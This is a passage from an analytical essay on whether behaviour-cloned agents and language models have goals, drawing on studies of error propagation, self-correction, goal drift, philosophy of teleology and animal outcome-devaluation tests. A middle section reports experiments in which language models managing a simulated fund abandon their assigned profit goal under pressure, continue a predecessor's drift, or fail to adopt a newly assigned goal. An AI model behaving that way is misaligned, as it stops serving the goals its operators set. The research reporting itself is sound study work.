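*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so always makes a profit. A model that learns from the trades without the trader's information will buy or sell at random, predict a profit either way, and lose half the time. Similarly, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper may guess "Maxwell". The name is then part of the text and looks as if it was written by someone who knew, so the model may continue as if Maxwell really were the author.

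Douglas and colleagues also describe a mistake about the player instead of the world, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and all other sequences lose. A model learns from players who choose at random, and an experimenter then asks it for the moves of a winner. Random players who start with a diamond go on to win a quarter of the time, so

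P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3

The model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three and wins two-thirds of its games. It could win them all by always starting with a diamond, because it would then always choose two more, as every winner who started that way did. But its first-round prediction is based on players who usually fail to follow a first diamond with two more.

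Records of a million more random players wouldn't change this, because 1/3 is the correct frequency, but retraining the model on its own winning games does. In its own games, a first diamond always leads to a win, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with one, and the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy in games of fixed length that give a reward only at the end, provided the first model gives every action some chance. When they tried it on noughts and crosses, two rounds raised a small transformer's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

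Retraining can correct a model's false conclusion without giving it the knowledge it lacked. Douglas and colleagues showed this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten of the code's settings were the same in every game and five varied, and the experts in the training data always knew all 15. The model learned the fixed settings. It also learned that the lock opens once a player has finished flipping switches, so it predicted success for its own guesses. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. A measure of the error in its predictions of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

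The marks are essential because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, a model retrained on its own text as if people had written it would only confirm its delusions. In reinforcement learning, rewards serve as such marks, which is one reason to expect the problem to shrink in models that have had a lot of this training.

### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B,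 had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that a model can have a low success rate on a long task even if its earlier errors don't cause later ones. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

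They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A stricter rule can make recovery impossible by definition. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) shows that if a benchmark accepts only the values on the original correct path, a model that has left the path can't score again because it can't work out those values.

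The fall in accuracy could have come from the length of the history or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, at error rates they chose, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the artificial answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and if anything this effect grew with model size.

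The same large models did the same sums almost perfectly after an error-free history, so lack of ability can't explain this result. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing the text in the most likely way, which larger models do better. The text includes the dictionary and the words, so no fact about the task is hidden. But the model can still infer from the history how reliable its writer is, much as the chess networks seemed to infer a player's skill.

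A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this inference can be. Suppose that 99% of writers are careful and get 1% of sums wrong, while the other 1% are careless and get half of them wrong. A perfect predictor starts with an error rate of 1.5%. One wrong sum is 50 times as likely from a careless writer, so after it the predicted error rate is 17%, and after two in a row it is 48%. Each correct sum roughly halves the odds of a careless writer again, so the predictor can return to accurate work, but it needs several correct sums to make up for one error. If it draws its answers from its predictions, it will make errors in clusters, and those clusters will match the text it learned from. (If it always chose the most likely answer, it might avoid them, because a careless writer's wrong sums are spread over many numbers. The calculation therefore can't be the whole explanation for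 models that answer this way.)

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether all or none of their earlier answers were wrong. They had learned to reason this way by reinforcement learning, which may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues read, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the training or the removal of earlier reasoning mattered more. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

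The other change was to keep only the most recent turns in the history. This kept Gemma3 12B, an ordinary model, accurate for longer, and shorter histories helped more. It works because the task requires only the latest total. Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

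Shortening the history didn't change the instructions or the network's weights. If the model had failed because it wasn't aiming for the right total, removing old answers shouldn't have helped. Errors that depend on chance events early in a run might also contribute to the increase in variance that Hägele and colleagues measured as reasoning got longer, although they didn't test this.

### Errors that persist without spreading

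Later work confirms that a model's own mistakes can make its later performance worse, but also shows that several mechanisms are involved. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* reports that by the sixth call to a software tool, small models' own earlier mistakes have reduced their ability by about 70%, compared with the same models given a clean history. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines a collection of failed agent runs and finds 74 in which the agents kept and reused something false, such as a wrong assumption in a plan.

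An error can persist without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger, without reasoning first, in which each line began with a counter that went up by one. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's past lines, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark each of these later steps as correct. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to that count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The model could count correctly throughout, but without the reminder its only source for the true number was its own last line.

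Repetition can also come from copying. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on tool calls that had just failed. When the models chose among four calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it, even though the history included the error message. Gumaan then replaced the message with one that reported neither success nor failure, and 83% of the effect remained. Most of the effect therefore came from having the text of the call in the history, so it needn't involve any inference about a careless writer. Copying is a less likely explanation for Sinha and colleagues' result, because the right total changes from turn to turn and there is no single wrong answer to repeat.

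*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models continue from errors because their training text does. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy from the first case to the second, so a model that was right 80% of the time in the first and 28% in the second would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. In the data sets that developers use to teach models to answer, typical examples contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction, so the most accurate prediction after a flat statement in such text is that the writer will stand by it.

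Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, without any training. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76% on math problems, although more than 98% of the examples weren't mathematical. Models that had learned to reason had little or no blind spot. So the ordinary models could have corrected many of these errors, but the preceding text made a correction improbable. A failure to recover therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the goal. As with the chess clones, it can come from accurately predicting text in which errors follow errors or stay uncorrected.

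This explanation has limits. Tsui planted the errors in the main test. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may well have been unable to catch the rest. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, moved a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning to an outside source, such as a user's message, without changing a character. In ten of 12 settings, this made models significantly more likely to point out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. But it didn't improve their final answers, because they often reached the right answer even when they didn't mention the mistake.

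A clean history is not always better, either. Gumaan found that deleting a failed call and starting again made small models repeat the call more often, because it returned them to the situation that had produced it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had two recent models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, take over tasks after an agent had entered a wrong value. The models got 50% of the next few values right. This fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in place. It rose to 66% when they added a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% for a note without content. The rewritten history and the truthful note differ in more than their truth, but the result suggests that a recorded error can help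 a model when it shows what still needs fixing.

### When the aim changes with the context

One can accept all this and still side with the original argument. If a few wrong sums or careless moves are enough to turn a model from skilled to unskilled work, then whatever directs its actions depends on the surrounding text. An expert who wants the right total still wants it after a mistake. Under the working definition, a goal has to hold across different circumstances. A system whose aim changes whenever its history changes doesn't meet that condition, though it might sometimes pursue the expert's goal.

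The best evidence for this view comes from tasks in which a model's aim can be distinguished from its skill. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The models were told to maximize profit, but messages during the run pressed them to favour low emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, shifted towards low emissions. The newer models kept to profit for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued to drift. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the assigned goal. Models that reasoned first drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

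A model's own past actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then told it to minimize emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

Some of the drift may reflect doubt about what the instructions meant. A clearer prompt eliminated the drift in GPT-5-mini, but most other models improved only slightly or not at all. Some models also seemed to recognize the right goal. They put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the unsuitable ones they had inherited, which looks more like an incomplete correction than a different aim. Lack of ability doesn't easily explain Qwen3-235B's behavior, though, since it had managed the fund well when it started with a clean history.

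This instability is expected in a model trained only to predict text. Its training data come from millions of writers with different aims, so there is no single expert whose goal it could have learned, and to predict accurately it must follow whichever aim the text suggests. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that such a model holds one writer's goal in every context. Growing errors in a running sum support the objection less, because a model that adds badly after a hundred wrong answers shows no sign of aiming at a different total. By contrast, after Qwen3-235B took over from GPT-4o-mini, it moved the fund's money toward shares that served the other goal.

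## Whether recovery is a sound test for having a goal

The argument from failed recovery assumes that a system with the expert's goal tends to return toward that goal after being displaced. Scientists and philosophers have linked goals to this kind of persistence since at least the 1940s, and some have made it part of the definition of having a goal. If that definition is right, recovery is an excellent test, but a clone that fails it may lack much less than the argument suggests.

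### Goals as a tendency to return

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock itself isn't purposeful because its movement doesn't head toward any final condition. The torpedo works by *negative feedback*, meaning its distance from the goal controls what it does next.

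Some feedback also involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it reacts to, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Only the cat comes close to having a goal under the working definition, which is something that selects actions for the outcome they lead to. But both would resume the chase if someone moved them slightly to one side, so this kind of recovery wouldn't reveal the difference.

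The philosopher Ernest Nagel described two marks of a goal-directed process, using the water content of blood as an example. Blood stays about 90% water because the kidneys and muscles adjust how fast they remove and release water. The process is *plastic* because it can reach 90% from many starting points and by different routes, and *persistent* because it compensates for disturbances within certain limits.

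Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* applies a similar idea to whole physical systems. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a wide range of starting points, its basin of attraction, to a small set of final states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.414. But every basin has limits, and a system pushed beyond them ends up somewhere else. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems. A tree, for example, is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent.

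If a goal is defined as a tendency to return, the premise is true by definition. But the conclusion that a clone lacks the goal of driving in the lane centre then means only that it tends not to return there, which is already clear from watching it. That conclusion couldn't explain the failure or help an engineer decide whether to collect more data or train the clone differently. A missing goal can explain a failure to return only if a system could have the goal and still fail to return.

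### Returning without a goal

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side. It is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel conceded that without a further condition nearly every process would count as goal-directed, so he also required the variables that control the process to be independent of each other. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Only the machine's construction links the two, whereas Nagel thought the laws of nature link the variables in the bowl.

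In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers and rejects six conditions that might exclude the marble. Dependence on construction doesn't exclude it, because the marble stops returning if someone shatters the bowl. Requiring complexity doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a steel pendulum that swings above an electromagnet, on a rubber band whose length varies with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. This system is complex but still has no goal. He concludes that part of what the marble lacks is value. Its return would contribute to a goal if, for example, some creature used a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance. He may be right about organisms, but value doesn't help much in deciding whether clones have goals, because a car that returns to its lane benefits its passengers whether or not anything in the car selected the way back.

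Memorized corrections raise the same problem and are closer to cloning. Suppose an engineer replaces the driving network with a table that lists a steering angle for every heading and every offset up to a metre from the lane centre. The car returns to the centre from every position in the table. It arguably also meets Nagel's extra condition, because the wheel could be at any angle in any position if the table didn't control it. Yet the table contains only angles, and nothing in the car predicts where they lead or compares the outcomes.

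The engineer chose each entry in the table for where it would take the car, but this doesn't show that the table stores a goal in another form. The engineer made those choices before the drive began, so if a tree falls across the way back, the entries stay the same and the car drives into it.

Flint makes a similar comparison with a ball in a valley. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could also make it take the ball somewhere else, while no comparably small change would redirect a ball rolling on its own. Recovery from many kinds of disturbance is therefore better evidence of a goal than recovery from a simple push, and the evidence is stronger still if someone can change the destination without changing the rest of the system.

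Even recovery around obstacles can be misleading evidence of a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses *Portia* spiders, which take long detours toward their prey even when the detour hides it from view. Experiments showed that the spiders choose each direction by a simple rule about the horizontal lines they can see, although they seem to scan the terrain and plan a route. A car that steered around a fallen tree might likewise be following a rule that happens to work near trees.

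Recovery also doesn't always show which goal a system has. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down during the day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. The plankton probably benefit from something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. To tell whether they respond to the light or the danger, we would have to change the light without changing the danger, as an artificial lamp does. Similarly, a car that returns to the lane centre on an ordinary road also returns to a fixed distance from the kerb, so its recovery doesn't show which of the two is its goal.

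### Having a goal and not returning

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The patient has no obvious difficulty at rest, but when someone asks the patient to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings from side to side, more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. The researchers compare this with a machine that steers toward a light but overshoots further on every turn. The controller on a line that overshot its target by more at each step behaved the same way.

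The patient intends to drink. If having a goal meant returning to course, the patient would lose the goal as the glass approached the mouth and regain it if someone steadied the hand.

Other failures have different causes. A walker in thick fog may want to get back to the path but not know where it is. If someone has secretly reversed a car's steering, the driver will turn toward the ditch *because* they want to reach the lane centre. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight, so it misses if the frog jumps. A salmon may head for its native stream after the stream has dried up. Okasha uses this last example against definitions that rely on feedback alone, because a stream that no longer exists can't send any signals. He also points out that people sometimes try another method when one fails, but sometimes change their minds or give up.

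A defender of the premise can answer that systems with goals *tend* to return, even if they don't always. People who want to get back to the path usually manage it, with fog and brain disease as exceptions. But they manage it because they usually know the terrain and what their movements do. A clone that has left the expert's path may know neither, so we can't assume from the human case that a clone with the expert's goal would tend to return.

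A better reply is that even a failed attempt to recover looks different from the behavior of something with no goal. The lost walker tries one direction and then another, and stops when they find the path. The patient's hand keeps heading for the mouth. Researchers could look for similar signs in a clone by checking whether its first correction goes the right way and whether it changes its method after a failure. This would be more informative than counting successes, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because a fixed rule can also correct in the right direction. Zeng and colleagues' robots repeatedly lined themselves up with a table leg because their expert had done so.

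### Changing what the outcome is worth

Nagel preferred to define goals by observable behavior because nobody can observe a program inside an organism. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, reviewing Nagel's *Teleology Revisited* in 1980, agreed with him. Okasha objects that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. If goal-directed processes have anything in common, he thinks, the best candidate is an inner representation of the end state that helps to produce the behavior. (Researchers can at least partly examine such representations in a neural network, as Arghal and colleagues did with a language model in a maze.)

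Psychologists have a behavioral test that bears on this more directly than recovery does. It is called *outcome devaluation*, and *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams:

1. Animals learn to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter gives them the food together with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, so they come to dislike the food.
3. The animals return to the lever, and the experimenter counts their presses while no food arrives.

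The experimenters must withhold the food in the last step, because otherwise the animals could learn to stop pressing from the unpleasant result. Without the food, they have to combine two things they learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that the food is now bad. A habit, meaning a fixed response to the lever, wouldn't change.

In Adams's work, animals with moderate training pressed less after devaluation. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that animals with extended training kept pressing. After extended training, the action apparently no longer depended on the value of its outcome.

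*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a recent experiment that didn't use poison. Mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. Before each test, they could freely drink either the flavour they had been working for or a different one for 45 minutes. Every mouse took both tests and drank similar amounts before each, so a full stomach couldn't explain a difference between the tests. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour that the lever used to deliver.

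The advantage over a recovery test is that the animal doesn't need any new skill. The lever is familiar, and only the value of the drink has changed. If the animal presses less than in the comparison test, lack of practice or poor control can't be the reason. But a system that fails to return to its lane may have no reason to go back, or it may be unable to.

An animal can also return to the right place without being sensitive to the outcome. Rats in a plus-shaped maze may learn to make a certain turn or to go to a certain place. Starting them from the opposite arm, much like displacing a car, shows which they have learned, since the same turn now leads to the wrong place. Researchers have traditionally treated going to the place as purposeful and making the turn as a habit, but *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that devaluation can test both kinds of rat. A rat that finds the right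 arm from a new starting point may still go there after the food has become repellent. Its behavior then counts as a habit, even though it has passed a version of the recovery test.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that a weak devaluation procedure can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Someone who still quite likes the reward has a good reason to keep working for it. Training also turns goal-directed actions into habits less reliably than early results suggested. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions stayed sensitive to their outcomes even after extensive training, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through repetition.

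The psychologist Anthony Dickinson adds a second requirement, that a goal-directed action must be sensitive to whether it causes the outcome. If the food starts to depend on a different action, the animal has to be able to learn this. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn new causal relationships. A driving clone with fixed weights and no memory would also fail the requirement, whatever it was aiming for, because it can't learn that someone has reversed its steering.

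An ordinary clone has no appetite that an experimenter could satisfy, so the devaluation test can't be applied to it directly. The closest equivalent is to change the desired outcome through one of the clone's inputs. comma.ai's world model passes a simple version of this test, since the car changes lanes when the model is given a later state in another lane. By contrast, when Menon and colleagues switched Qwen3-235B's goal from profit to low emissions partway through a run, the model carried on as before, much as overtrained rats do after devaluation.

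A clone could also pass the test by copying. If the recordings include drivers who stop at a petrol station when the tank is low and drive past when it is full, the clone can learn the same response to the fuel gauge without representing what petrol is for. To exclude this, the experimenter has to change the value of the outcome in a way the recordings don't cover, for example by announcing that the station has run out of petrol. The clone may then fail because it doesn't understand the announcement. So the test avoids the problem of unfamiliar states for rats, which already have appetites, but not entirely for clones.

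### Whether a good imitator needs goals

Rohin Shah gave imitation learning as an example of how to build an agent that isn't goal-directed. In an online exchange with Shah, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that if the expert is goal-directed, an imitator that generalizes beyond its training data seemingly has to perform the same sort of computation as the expert, since it is hard to see how else it could predict what the expert would do in a new situation. Dai added that an imitator that can't generalize seems more like a tool than an agent.

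Dai's point about successful generalization is strongest when the new situations vary a lot. A table with a correction for every combination of 100 offsets, 100 headings and 100 speeds has a million entries. Allowing for one obstacle in any of 100 positions raises this to 100 million, and a second obstacle raises it to 10 billion. A program that predicts where each steering angle leads and picks a safe one needs hardly any additions to handle the obstacles. If a clone of modest size handled all these cases, its success would be better explained by some computation about outcomes than by stored reactions.

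Most recoveries observed in clones are much less demanding. Pomerleau's network and the kart controller extended a set of reactions to similar situations, and DARP adjusts what the expert did in nearby states. Dai's "how else" has an answer for this kind of generalization. The spiders suggest that simple rules can handle more situations than observers expect, because the rules can use regularities in the environment.

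An imitator that computes with the expert's goal might still not have that goal as its own. Shah's intuition was that if he switched from one goal to another and his AI assistant switched with him, the assistant had been directed at whatever he wanted, not at the first goal. Another commenter, ESRogs, asked whether he was imagining a system that keeps learning from the person, since a network that had finished training while its expert pursued one goal would probably keep pursuing it after the expert switched to another. Shah agreed and said he had been thinking of a system that keeps learning. His intuition therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary clone, whose weights stay fixed after training.

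Another objection in the same discussion does apply to it. Greater capability helps a person achieve their own objectives, but it only makes an imitator better at imitating that person. A more accurate chess clone, for example, reproduces weak players' mistakes more faithfully.

Dai's cautious remark about imitators that can't generalize is close to the argument from failed recovery. It makes sense as practical advice, because if a clone works only near its training data, it is better to predict its behavior elsewhere by studying the network and the data than by assuming it will find a way to reach the expert's goal. Shah himself expected current imitation learning to extrapolate "somehow" in new situations, not necessarily as the person would.

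The remark is less secure as a claim about what the clone computes. The learner in the task with the trap could have a precise goal and still fail to generalize to a rare state. A clone might also select actions for their outcomes only when it interprets the scene correctly. Flint's rim allows for such cases, since a system can reliably reach its target from inside the basin but not from outside it.

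Success at a task isn't conclusive evidence of a goal either. Shah said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is goal-directed when it searches ahead through possible moves. He wouldn't call its network goal-directed without the search, even though it would still beat most people.

### What a failure is worth

Bayes' theorem can express how much a failed recovery should change anyone's mind. Let F be a failure to return, G the hypothesis that the clone has the expert's goal, and N the hypothesis that it doesn't, which includes clones with some other goal. Then

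P(N | F) = P(F | N) P(N) / [P(F | N) P(N) + P(F | G) P(G)]

All the figures in the table are invented for illustration, and each row starts with even odds between N and G.

| What the clone has learned about off-centre states | Chance of failing without the goal | Chance of failing with the goal | P(N) after a failure | P(N) after a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
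| How to recognize them and what steering does there | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% | 11% |
| All of that, plus the expert's corrections | 0.25 | 0.20 | 56% | 48% |

The top row repeats the figures from the first drifting-car example, and a failure again hardly changes the odds. Coverage and knowledge of the dynamics make a failure much more informative, almost entirely because a clone that has the goal is then less likely to fail (0.20 rather than 0.90). The 0.20 figure also assumes that the clone uses the ability it has, which the chess clones didn't always do.

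In the bottom row, the clone can succeed by copying the expert's corrections, as the kart did after DAgger, so neither failing nor returning to the centre gives much evidence about goals. To get the figures in the middle row, the clone would need experience of off-centre states and would have to learn what steering does in them without being shown the way back. For example, it could practise with random steering and learn to predict where the car goes.

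The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially sees a 20% chance that the clone lacks the goal would raise it to about 53%, rather than 82%, after a failure in the middle row.

Repeating the test from the same starting position adds little evidence, because a clone with fixed weights that misreads the road half a metre left of centre will probably misread it on every run. Twenty failures in the conditions of the top row would raise an even chance that the clone lacks the goal to about 75% only if they were independent. Testing from 20 different starting positions would be more informative, particularly if they included some where a familiar correction leads to the wrong place.
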